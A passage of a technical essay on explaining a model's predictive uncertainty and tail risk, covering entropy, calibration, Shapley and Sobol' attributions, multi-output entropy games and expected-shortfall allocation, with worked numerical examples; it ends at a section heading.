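# Explaining a model's uncertainty and tail risk, not only its predictions

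## What it means to explain a model's uncertainty and tails

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies why a model produces the outputs it does. A bank might ask which facts about an applicant led a model to predict default, and a developer might ask which components of a language model led it to refuse a request. Most methods explain a single output or an average one. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the uncertainty around an output can vary widely from one input to the next, and that very few researchers had tried to explain it. Explaining a model's uncertainty and tails means finding out why the model is unsure, why its confidence is sometimes wrong, and what produces its rare extreme outputs.

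Rare outputs matter because a language model can answer so many queries. If a model answers a million queries a day and each response has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, it will produce about one harmful response a day on average, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calculates. A tester who reads 10,000 of its responses before release has a 99% chance of finding no harmful ones.

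### Distributions and their tails

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model gives to all its possible outputs for an input. For a language model the outputs are texts, which the model builds one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, a decoding procedure picks one, and the model repeats the computation with that token added. The probability of a whole text y in answer to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

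p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Such products shrink fast. A hundred-token answer in which every token has probability 0.9 has a probability of only about 0.00003, so the chance of one exact wording is rarely interesting. People want the total probability of all texts that share a property, such as being correct or being harmful. The uncertainty also depends on which property is chosen. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "10 cents" and "$0.10", which are different outputs when compared by their tokens but the same output when compared by meaning.

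Several numbers summarise a distribution. The mean is its average. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Where the outputs are categories and have no distances between them, researchers usually turn to entropy, the average of minus the log probability of the outcome:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit of entropy is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has about 0.08 bits. Entropy measures unpredictability, not danger, so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance adds only about 0.00002 bits, whether it is a misspelling or a recipe for a poison.

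Quantiles and tails come closer to that. The 99% quantile is the value that the output stays below 99% of the time. The tail is the part of the distribution beyond some extreme threshold, and tail risk is the probability, or the expected size, of outcomes there. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, give the definition a form that suits language models. They score each response y with a severity r(y), fix a threshold τ, and ask for

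P[r(y) ≥ τ]

when the prompts come from a stated distribution. In one of their applications the severity is simply the length of the response, since a model that rambles on for thousands of tokens costs its operator money. The probability belongs to the model and the prompt distribution jointly, and a different set of prompts gives a different number. Their own prompts come from an artificial construction, so they present their results as controlled reference measures and decline to read them as rates in deployment.

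A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than exponentially. If one quantity exceeds t with probability e^−t and another does so with probability 1/t², raising the threshold from 10 to 20 makes an excess about 22,000 times rarer for the first but only four times rarer for the second. A tester who has seen a few values above 10 can therefore nearly dismiss the chance of exceeding 20 for the first quantity, but not for the second.

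### Activations, logits and probes

The probabilities come out of a computation that researchers can inspect. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, turns each input token into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, each layer adding its own contribution to what the earlier ones wrote. The numbers computed inside the network along the way are its activations. At the end the network converts the last vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

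pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. A token whose logit lies 12 below that of the favourite is about 160,000 times less likely, but its probability is never exactly zero. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Temperature sampling draws at random from the probabilities, after sharpening or flattening them, and so any text at all has some chance of appearing unless the operator adds a rule that cuts off unlikely tokens. For a harmful text, then, the sensible thing to ask is how rare it is.

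A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a property from another model's activations, such as whether the answer that model is about to give is correct. Probes need labelled examples, but they can detect information that is lost in the output. Liang and colleagues gave a mathematics question to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The sampled answers all agreed but were wrong, so their spread gave no sign of the error. The activations nevertheless lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is one query chosen as an illustration, and it shows only that activations can indicate uncertainty when the spread of the answers does not.

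### Calibration, and two kinds of uncertainty

Liang and colleagues use "uncertainty" to mean the spread of a model's predictions and "confidence" to mean the model's belief that its prediction is correct. Only confidence can be checked against a right answer. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% confidence should be right. The common measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that this measure is sensitive to bin size.

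The binning is a serious weakness for rare events. A bin that runs from 0 to 10% includes stated chances of both one in a hundred and one in a million, so a model could be wrong by a factor of 10,000 about how often something terrible happens and still look well calibrated.

Researchers also divide uncertainty by its origin. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. The usual calculation, which Gillis and Trappenberg set out, needs several plausible models for the same task:

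entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + disagreement among the models

The entropy of the models' averaged prediction is the sum of their average entropy, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty, and their disagreement, which counts as epistemic. The disagreement is the mutual information between the output and the model's parameters. If two models each give even odds on a yes-or-no question, the averaged prediction is even and has an entropy of 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one model is certain of yes and the other is certain of no, the averaged prediction and its entropy are the same, but the whole bit is epistemic. For numerical outputs, the variance of the averaged prediction is the sum of the average of the models' variances, which is aleatoric, and the variance of their means, which is epistemic.

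The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the formula suggests. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the field's definitions, considers a case much like the one with two certain and opposed models. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum there if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. Other researchers give the term a third meaning, tied to how well the training data supports a prediction. The same source of uncertainty can also be classed as either type. A coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, yet somebody who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model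 of the situation. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further, finding the two-way view contradictory and proposing a replacement. The terms remain useful, but a figure for "epistemic uncertainty" means little unless its author says which models went into the calculation.

### Three sources of variation in a language model

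With language models, asking what the researchers varied is usually more informative. They can change the prompt, draw several samples from the same prompt, or keep the prompt and decoding rule fixed and swap in other models that the same training might plausibly have produced.

The distinction between prompts and samples has an exact form. For a score A that depends on a question x and on the random draws ε made in answering it, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the law of total variance:

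Var[A] = Varₓ[E_ε(A)] + Eₓ[Var_ε(A)]

The total variance of a model's score is the variance of the average score across prompts plus the average variance within a prompt. To see why this split matters for harm, suppose two chatbots receive the same thousand prompts equally often. The erratic one answers every prompt harmfully with probability 0.001, while the brittle one always answers one particular prompt harmfully and never any other. They have the same overall harm rate and the same total variance, but the erratic chatbot's variance is all between repeated answers to the same prompt, and the brittle one's is all between prompts. Someone who repeats a single request a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the erratic chatbot, whereas repeating a request to the brittle one doesn't change whether the answer is harmful.

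Per-prompt risk is the probability that a model's sampled response to a given prompt is harmful. Angell and colleagues estimate it by holding the prompt fixed and studying the sampled responses. Eshra and colleagues use greedy decoding throughout, so all the variation comes from the prompts. Both groups describe their subject as tails, but their probabilities are not comparable.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, varied each of the three in turn on trivia questions. They took one answer to each of five paraphrases of a question, then five answers to one wording with different random seeds, then one answer from each of five separately fine-tuned copies of the model. Each time they grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy over the groups. When asked who voiced Gomez in a cartoon based on *The Addams Family*, Google's Gemma 3 27B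 consistently gave the expected answer, John Astin, under greedy decoding, but sometimes said Ted Cassidy under temperature sampling. The same model consistently named the wrong film as Walter Matthau's first movie, an error that resampling would not flag. Disagreement among the five copies, which should help in such cases, was no better than chance at picking out wrong trivia answers, perhaps because five light fine-tunings of one network poorly represent the full range of models that training could have produced. The group also warns that the three measures overlap and do not add up to a total.

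The share of variance from each source depends on what one measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, sampling each model 100 times on each of 10 prompts. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality, but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas. Repeated sampling of one model with one prompt accounted for 11% and 34% respectively. The choice of model explained 41% and 51%, but the models were different companies' products, and a difference between two products is not uncertainty about either of them.

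### Attribution and the Shapley value

An attribution divides a number among its possible causes. The number is one output value or the average output in a point-prediction attribution, and a measure of spread, such as variance or entropy, in an uncertainty attribution. The causes may be input features, such as a patient's age or a word in a prompt, or parts of the network.

The best-known rule for the division comes from the theory of cooperative games. Call the causes features, and let v(S) be the value of the chosen quantity when only the features in the set S are present. This v is the value function. The Shapley value of feature j, out of d features, is

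φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change that j makes when it joins S. The first bracket is a weight, namely the fraction of all possible orders of adding features in which exactly the members of S come before j. So the Shapley value is the average change that j makes over all orders. The shares always add up to the difference between the value with every feature present and the value with none, and the rule is the only one that satisfies this condition together with a few other natural ones, for instance that interchangeable features receive equal shares.

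The formula does not specify v, which is usually the average prediction. Watson and colleagues give a simple case in which this choice fails. Suppose Y is normally distributed with mean X and variance Z². Attributing the average prediction assigns everything to X and nothing to Z, even though Z determines how far to trust the prediction. They propose replacing the average with entropy.

Explaining a model's uncertainty is different from measuring the uncertainty of an explanation. If a doctor's diagnostic system makes an uncertain prediction about a scan, an uncertainty attribution indicates which parts of the scan contribute to that uncertainty. The uncertainty of an explanation is the instability of the attribution itself, as when a method that uses random sampling ranks the same features differently on two runs. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues,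 2026) describes conditions under which the two coincide. The procedure is to train several versions of a model, explain each version's prediction, and use the variance of the explanations to explain the variance of the predictions. This is valid if the attribution method is deterministic, is linear in the prediction, and gives shares that add up to the prediction. It fails for explainers that draw random samples, because their explanations would vary even if every version of the model predicted the same thing.

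### An example with two features

Let a model's output be

Y = 10a + (1 + 4b)e

where a and b are features equal to 0 or 1, and e is random noise with a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Call any output above 14 harmful. Feature a moves the output up by 10, and feature b multiplies the noise by five.

| a | b | Mean | Variance | 99.9% quantile | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
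| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.1 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 13.1 | 0.00003 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25 | 15.5 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 25.5 | 0.21 |

The probability of harm depends on how many standard deviations the threshold is above the mean. With a alone, the threshold is 4 above the mean and the standard deviation is 1, so the distance is 4 standard deviations. With b alone, the threshold is 14 above the mean, but the standard deviation is 5, so the distance is only 2.8 standard deviations. Harm is therefore about 80 times more likely with b alone, even though the mean is lower.

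Now apply the Shapley formula, treating an absent feature as 0. For the mean, v is 0 with no features, 10 with a, 0 with b and 10 with both. Feature a adds 10 in either order and gets 10; b gets nothing. For the variance, the four values are 1, 1, 25 and 25, so b gets 24 and a gets nothing. (Treating an absent feature as 0 is a choice. If a were instead an unknown coin flip when absent, ignorance of a would itself spread out Y, and its share of the variance would no longer be zero.)

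A safety team that relied on the attribution of the mean would watch for a and ignore b, and would rank the two middle rows of the table in the wrong order. A team that relied on the attribution of the variance would do better by watching for b, but it would have no reason to treat the last two rows differently, even though their harm probabilities differ by a factor of about 80. Most of the danger arises when the features occur together, and only an attribution of the harm probability itself would assign each feature a share of it.

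Using both the mean and variance attributions works in this example because the mean and variance completely determine a normal distribution, but it stops working once the noise is heavy-tailed. If e instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to keep its variance at 1, every mean and variance in the table stays the same. The probability of harm with a alone, however, rises from 0.00003 to about 0.003.

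Explaining the distribution is easier in this example than in practice because the formula for Y is known. Nobody has such a formula for a large language model. Researchers have to estimate the spread and the tail from samples or from the network's internals, and the estimates are likely to be worst for the rarest outcomes. A team could also skip explanation and spend the same effort on drawing more samples and counting the harmful ones. An explanation of the mean can provably miss the cause of a rare output. It is still an empirical question whether explaining the distribution helps people anticipate rare harmful outputs better than explaining point predictions does, and early enough to be useful.

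## Theory: dividing variance and entropy among the inputs

Dividing uncertainty among inputs requires an exact identity that breaks a measure of spread into parts. For variance this is the law of total variance, which Wang used to separate prompts from samples. Take an output Y and an input X, and write the distance between Y and its mean as a sum:

Y − E[Y] = (Y − E[Y|X]) + (E[Y|X] − E[Y])

Now square both sides and average. For any fixed X the first bracket averages to zero and the second is a constant, so their product contributes nothing, which leaves

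Var[Y] = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X])

The variance of the conditional means is the part that X explains. The average conditional variance is what remains for someone who knows X.

### Variance across many inputs

With several independent inputs, the same reasoning separates the effect of each input alone from the effects of combinations. The function f splits into a constant, one term for each input, one for each pair, and so on, where each term holds only what the terms with fewer inputs leave out. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. An input's first-order Sobol' index is the variance of its own term. Its total-effect index also includes the variance of every interaction involving that input. Practitioners usually report both as fractions of the total variance.

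An interaction between inputs belongs to no single input. First-order Sobol' indices leave interactions out, and total-effect indices count each one once for every input involved. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, recommend the Shapley value, where the value of a set of inputs S is the variance it explains, Var(E[f | x_S]). If the inputs are independent, this splits the variance of each interaction evenly among the inputs involved, so each input's share lies between its first-order and total-effect indices.

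The earlier example, Y = 10a + (1 + 4b)e, shows what these numbers measure. Let a and b be fair coin flips, and treat the noise e as a third input. The multiplier 1 + 4b averages 3 and is always 2 above or below that. So a contributes 25 to the variance, e contributes 9, and the interaction between b and e contributes 4.

| Input | First-order index | Total-effect index | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
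| a | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| b | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| e | 9 | 13 | 11 |

The Shapley shares add up to the total variance of 38, and b gets only 2 of it. In the earlier calculation, b got all 24 units of added variance and a got none. The results differ because the earlier calculation divided the variance of the output for one given input, while this one divides the variance across a population of inputs. Most of that population variance arises because a moves the mean. Explaining why a model is unsure about a particular case requires the earlier kind of calculation, and a large Sobol' index cannot replace it.

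*VARSHAP* (2025) explains a single case by fixing the features in S at their values for that case, perturbing the rest at random, and using the variance of the model's output as v(S). For a linear model with independent perturbations, the size of feature j's contribution is wⱼ²Var(Xⱼ), where wⱼ is its weight. All of that variance comes from the perturbations rather than the model's uncertainty, so even a model that outputs a single number with no probabilities would have a VARSHAP attribution.

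When the inputs are dependent, the division of f into terms is no longer unique, and a Sobol' index is no longer a percentage of variance, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains. Shapley shares remain non-negative and still add up to the total, but an input that does not affect f can receive a positive share. Suppose f = x₁, and x₂ is a normal variable that has correlation ρ with x₁. Then x₂ explains a fraction ρ² of the variance if it comes first in the order and none if it comes second, so its share is the average, ρ²/2, or 32% when ρ is 0.8. Owen and Prieur regard such answers as reasonable because x₂ carries information about the output. An engineer who wants to know which input to repair would disagree, because changing x₂ alone would not change f.

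### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble consists of several separately trained models that predict the same quantity. If X in the law of total variance is the choice of model, the variance of the conditional means is the disagreement between the models' predictions. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), like most of the literature, labels this disagreement epistemic. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) divides it among the input features.

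Let M models give predictions y₁, …, y_M with average ȳ, so that the quantity to explain is

s² = (1/M) Σₘ (yₘ − ȳ)²

Suppose an ordinary attribution method has already written each prediction as a sum over features, yₘ = Σᵢ Rᵢₘ, where Rᵢₘ is the share of feature i in model m's prediction. With R̄ᵢ as the average share of feature i across the models, the distance of a prediction from the average is also a sum over features:

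yₘ − ȳ = Σᵢ (Rᵢₘ − R̄ᵢ)

Squaring it produces one product for every pair of features, and averaging those products over the models gives covariances:

s² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)

The predictive variance is thus the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix of the attributions. Computing it takes only one ordinary explanation per model. For linear models, if a feature's attribution is its weight times its value, the entry for features i and j is Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ)xᵢxⱼ. A feature contributes on its own only if its value is nonzero and the models disagree about its weight.

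The result requires the shares to add up to the prediction, and some well-known methods satisfy this only up to a constant. Shapley values, for example, add up to the prediction minus the model's average prediction. If the models have different averages, the matrix sums to the variance of these differences, and recovering s² requires including each model's average as an extra "feature". The identity also doesn't establish whether any single entry is meaningful. That depends on the attribution method and on Bley and colleagues' decision to attribute the product of two models' outputs by multiplying their attributions. They justify this decision by showing that it keeps the totals right and leaves irrelevant features at zero.

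A matrix is hard to read, so they offer two summaries with one number per feature. The first keeps only the diagonal, which holds the variance of each feature's share, and omits the covariances between features. Suppose two models both predict that a room will rent for $40 a night. One model attributes $30 to floor area and $10 to the number of beds, and the other does the reverse. Each feature's share has a variance of 100, and their covariance is −100. The four entries of the matrix sum to zero because the models predict the same price. The diagonal alone sums to 200, which suggests that both features contribute uncertainty to a prediction that has none. The diagonal can also understate the variance. If one model attributes $30 to each feature and the other attributes $10 to each, the predictions are $60 and $20 and their variance is 400, but the diagonal still sums to 200.

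The other summary adds up each row, which gives Cov(Rᵢ, y), the covariance between a feature's share and the whole prediction. These sums do add up to s². They are also the Shapley values of a game, described by Owen and Prieur, in which the value of a set of features is the variance of the sum of their shares. Adding feature i to a set changes this variance by Var(Rᵢ) plus twice the covariance of Rᵢ with the share of each feature already there. Each other feature comes before i in half of all orders, so the average change is Var(Rᵢ) plus each covariance once, which is the row sum. Unlike a diagonal entry, a row sum can be negative, which means that the feature's share tends to offset the disagreement. In theory the row sums are the better summary, but the diagonal scored better in Bley and colleagues' own feature-removal tests, perhaps because interactions change quickly as one moves away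 from the original input.

### From variance to entropy

Entropy, which is defined without distances between outcomes, follows a similar law. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proves that the usual ways of splitting entropy and variance are both cases of one generalised law of total variance, each with its own measure of distance between predictions.

The analogy weakens for continuous outputs, whose entropy, unlike their variance, can be negative. For example, a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1 has an entropy of about −0.88 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Changing the unit of measurement from metres to centimetres also adds 4.6 nats without making anything less certain. Differences in entropy between predictions in the same units stay the same, so it is meaningful to say that a feature adds 0.3 nats, but not that it accounts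 for 30% of the entropy.

Dividing the epistemic part of entropy is also difficult because the usual measure, mutual information, lacks some desirable properties. According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), it is not largest under complete ignorance, and it does not always grow when the models' predictions move further apart around the same average. An attribution of mutual information can therefore satisfy every Shapley axiom and still divide a quantity that mismeasures epistemic uncertainty.

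### Entropy-based Shapley values

Watson and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and change the value function. Let x be the input to explain and x_S the values of the features in S. Their two entropy games are

v_H(S) = H(Y | x_S)

v_H*(S) = E[ H(Y | X) | X_S = x_S ]

The first is the entropy of Y for someone who knows only the features in S. The second is the entropy of Y given every feature, averaged over the possible values of the features outside S. They differ in whether the averaging comes before or after taking the entropy, and this order determines what the attribution measures.

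v_H shows which features help somebody predict Y, whereas v_H* shows which features make this input noisier than most. In the earlier example with b known to be 0, somebody who does not know a faces two narrow peaks under v_H, one around 0 and one around 10, so learning a removes almost exactly one bit of uncertainty. Under v_H*, learning a changes nothing, because the entropy is the same for a = 0 and a = 1. At an input with b = 1, v_H* assigns b about 1.16 bits, the amount by which the entropy of the noise there exceeds the average.

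The shares under v_H therefore sum to H(Y|x) − H(Y), the change in entropy from knowing nothing to knowing x, while those under v_H* sum to H(Y|x) − H(Y|X), the entropy at x minus the average entropy over all inputs. Under either, learning a particular fact can raise uncertainty. In one of Watson and colleagues' examples, Y is 1 with probability 0.75 when X = 1 and 0.5 when X = 0, and X = 1 in 80% of cases. Before X is known, Y is 1 with probability 0.7. Learning that X = 0 lowers this probability to 0.5, which raises the entropy of Y from 0.88 bits to 1 bit.

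They also analyse a game based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions:

v_KL(S) = −D_KL( p(Y|x) ‖ p(Y|x_S) )

The divergence measures how far the prediction from partial information is from the full prediction. Unlike v_H*, it detects the effect of a feature such as a, which shifts the distribution without widening it. Replacing the divergence with the cross entropy, as an earlier proposal did, gives each feature the same share because the two value functions differ only by a constant.

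All this theory assumes that we know the joint distribution of features and outcomes exactly and can enumerate every set of features. Neither assumption holds in practice. With 40 features, there are over 500 billion sets for each feature, though the Shapley weights are so uneven that about 0.1% of the sets account for half of the total weight. More seriously, v_H requires a prediction of Y from every partial input, and a trained model normally accepts only complete ones. The v_H* game requires only complete inputs, with values for the missing features drawn from a reference distribution. Watson and colleagues leave the choice of that distribution to the user. Drawing each feature independently may produce inputs unlike any in the training data, and drawing them jointly requires another model.

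### The link to conditional independence

Y is conditionally independent of a feature Xⱼ given the features X_S if, once X_S is known, learning Xⱼ never changes the distribution of Y. Watson and colleagues prove that, for v_H and v_KL, this holds exactly when adding j to S leaves the value unchanged at every possible input. This equivalence isn't guaranteed for the ordinary game on average predictions, because a feature can change the distribution without changing the average.

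A zero at one particular input is weaker evidence. Let X and Z be fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. When X = Z = 1, that probability is 0.5. Knowing only that X = 1 puts it at 0.6, and knowing nothing puts it at 0.4. Learning X adds nothing under v_KL, because 0.6 and 0.4 are equally far from 0.5, and nothing under v_H, because they have the same entropy, even though X affects Y. Such exact cancellations have measure zero, meaning a randomly chosen distribution would almost surely not have one, but Watson and colleagues warn that near-cancellations may be common in finite data.

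The theorem applies only to the change when a feature joins one specific set. A Shapley value averages such changes over all sets, and positive and negative changes can cancel. The theorem also does not cover v_H*, the game that Watson and colleagues use throughout their experiments. The example shows that it could not, because feature a moves the output by 10 but v_H* gives it zero at every input. A user who discards the features with zero shares under v_H* may be discarding the best predictors of the outcome.

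### Dividing entropy along a path

*Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* (Perez, Skalski and colleagues, 2021) divides entropy among pixels without using sets of features. The method starts from a reference image about which the classifier is nearly certain and gradually changes it into the image to explain. Each pixel's share is the total change in entropy that results from changes in that pixel along the way. By the gradient theorem, the shares sum to the difference in entropy between the two images, which is nearly all the entropy of the final one.

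The shares depend on the starting image and the route. On a straight route from an all-black image, a pixel that is black in both images never changes, so it gets no share even if its blackness confuses the classifier. Perez and colleagues therefore use a generative model to find a similar, unambiguous image of the same predicted class and to keep most of the route among realistic images. Their baseline is a near-certain prediction, while the baseline of v_H* is the average input. For an image exactly as ambiguous as the average, Watson and colleagues' shares sum to zero, but Perez and colleagues' sum to all of its entropy. Both baselines are valid, but a user who compares the two sets of shares without noticing the difference will be misled.

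### Outputs with several parts

Many outputs have parts that depend on each other. A weather forecast gives a temperature for every hour, and a language model's answer is a sequence of tokens. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, extended v_H* to outputs Y₁, …, Y_T. They define three value functions, in each of which the average runs over the features missing from S:

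- marginal: E[ H(Yₜ | X) ], for each part separately
- sequential: E[ H(Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁, X) ], for each part given the earlier ones
- joint: E[ H(Y₁, …, Y_T | X) ], for the whole output

The chain rule of entropy connects the sequential and joint games. The uncertainty of a whole sequence is the uncertainty of its first part, plus that of the second part for somebody who has seen the first, and so on:

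H(Y₁, …, Y_T) = Σₜ H(Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁)

This equation holds for every input, so it still holds after averaging, and the joint value function is the sum of the sequential ones. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function, a feature's joint share is the sum of its sequential shares. Its marginal shares need not add up to the joint share unless the parts are independent given the input. Their sum differs from the joint share by the feature's share of the total correlation, a standard measure of dependence equal to the sum of the marginal entropies minus the joint entropy.

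Two outputs are enough to see the difference. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ. Each has a marginal entropy of ½ ln(2πe), about 1.42 nats, whatever ρ is. Their joint entropy is

H(Y₁, Y₂) = ln(2πe) + ½ ln(1 − ρ²)

Let a feature c do nothing except raise ρ from 0 to 0.8.

| Entropy in nats | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁ alone | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Y₂ alone | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0 |
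| Y₂ given Y₁ | 1.42 | 0.91 | −0.51 |
| Both together | 2.84 | 2.33 | −0.51 |
| Total correlation | 0 | 0.51 | +0.51 |

Attributing the entropy of each output separately gives c a share of zero, because the marginal entropies never change. The joint game gives c −0.51 nats relative to a baseline of c = 0, or about half that if the baseline averages over inputs where c is 0 and 1 equally often. Koenen and colleagues built a four-output version of this case, in which the feature that affected only the correlations got a marginal share of zero and the largest negative sequential share.

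The sequential shares depend on the order of the parts. Here the whole −0.51 belongs to Y₂, but it would belong to Y₁ if Y₂ came first. This matters little for forecasts and text, which have a natural order. For a set of medical measurements with no natural order, the joint share is still well defined, but its division among the parts is arbitrary.

### Which axioms cause the blind spot

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, proved that the zero for c is no accident of one method. They consider games whose value is a list of numbers, one per output, and require the four Shapley axioms to hold for the list as a whole:

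- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value gets zero.
- Additivity: the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each.

The only rule that satisfies all four is the ordinary Shapley value applied to each output separately.

An all-or-nothing game shows why. Suppose a set of features earns 1 unit in output 1 if it contains both i and j, earns nothing otherwise, and never earns anything in output 2. The dummy axiom gives every other feature zero. Symmetry gives i and j the same list, and efficiency makes the two lists add up to (1, 0), so each must be (½, 0), with no credit in output 2. Every game is a weighted sum of all-or-nothing games that each involve one output, so additivity extends the conclusion to every game.

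For c, the dummy axiom is sufficient: c changes none of the marginal entropies, so it gets zero. The other axioms matter because together they rule out any rule that would combine the outputs' shares to recover the dependence. Biccari and colleagues note that joint explanations are still possible if an axiom is relaxed. Koenen and colleagues' solution is simpler. They keep all four axioms and use joint entropy as the value function, which the theorem allows because joint entropy is a single number and the theorem doesn't restrict what that number measures. The failure to detect dependence therefore comes from the choice of marginal entropies as much as from the axioms. Bley and colleagues' method also misses dependence between outputs, because it adds up their variances and leaves out the covariances.

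### What the theorems do not guarantee

Every identity here concerns a model's predicted distribution, which may be wrong. If a classifier gives 99.9% probability to one of two classes, its predictive entropy is about 0.01 bits, and a Shapley calculation will divide the gap between that figure and the average exactly, whether or not the class is correct. An ensemble whose members all make the same mistake has zero variance. If their attributions also agree, every entry of the covariance matrix is zero, and the explanation gives the user no warning of the mistake. The theorems also do not make the shares causal, so a large share for a feature does not imply that measuring it better, or changing it in the world, would make the outcome more predictable.

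Explaining a real model also requires estimating the entropies. This is easy when the model's output distribution is normal, because the formulas need only its covariance matrix. Other models may provide only samples. Estimators based on the distances between neighbouring samples need more data as the number of parts grows, and fitting a normal distribution introduces bias if the true one is skewed or heavy-tailed. Koenen and colleagues found that two of their estimators disagreed substantially on Chronos, a pretrained forecasting model, and they could not determine how much of the error came from each.

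The risk of harm can rise as uncertainty falls, even with exact entropies and a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose harm occurs only if Y₁ and Y₂ both exceed 3. When they are independent, the probability of harm is 0.0000018. When c raises their correlation to 0.8, the probability rises to about 0.0004, roughly 200 times as high, while the joint entropy falls. The joint game therefore gives c a negative share, which a reader would naturally find reassuring.

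## Theory: dividing tail risk among its causes

A feature can lower a model's entropy and still make harm more likely, so a team that wants to know what causes harm has to divide the tail risk itself among its causes. Most of the theory for this comes from finance, where banks hold capital against rare losses, and from reliability engineering, which studies rare failures of systems such as dykes and satellites.

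### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Banks usually describe the tail of a loss L with two numbers. Value-at-risk is the quantile q_α at a chosen level α, such as 99%. Expected shortfall is the mean loss beyond that quantile:

ES_α(L) = E[ L | L ≥ q_α ]

This formula is for continuous distributions. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (Tasche, 2007) uses a more general definition, which averages the value-at-risk over all levels from α to 1. For standard normal noise at the 99.9% level, the value-at-risk is 3.09 and the expected shortfall is 3.37.

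Value-at-risk depends only on where the tail starts, which can make it misleading. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing $100. At the 95% level, each loan has a value-at-risk of zero. The chance that at least one defaults is 7.8%, so the pair has a value-at-risk of $100, as if spreading money over two loans created risk. The expected shortfall is $80 for each loan and $103 for the pair, which is less than the $160 total for the two loans separately.

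### When the loss is a sum

Suppose a company's chatbot costs it $50 every day in refunds, and another $1,000 in compensation on one random day in a hundred. Refunds make up 83% of the average daily cost, but only 5% of the cost on the worst 1% of days.

The same calculation works for any loss that is a sum of parts, L = L₁ + … + Lₙ. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the average runs only over the worst cases:

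ES_α(L) = Σᵢ E[ Lᵢ | L ≥ q_α ]

Each part's share is its expected size given that the total is in the tail. This is the Euler allocation from finance, named after Euler's theorem on functions that double when all their inputs double. Such a function equals the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by the function's derivative with respect to that input. The inputs here are the sizes of the parts, and the derivative of expected shortfall with respect to the size of part i is the conditional mean above. Enlarging a part slightly also moves some cases into the tail and others out of it, but their losses are all very near q_α, so this exchange barely changes the average. The same method gives E[Lᵢ | L = q_α] for value-at-risk and Cov(Lᵢ, L)/sd(L) for the standard deviation.

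Tasche prefers these shares for an economic reason. If a part earns more per unit of allocated risk than the portfolio does, holding slightly more of it should improve the portfolio's ratio of profit to risk, and only the Euler allocation guarantees this.

### Two meanings of a share

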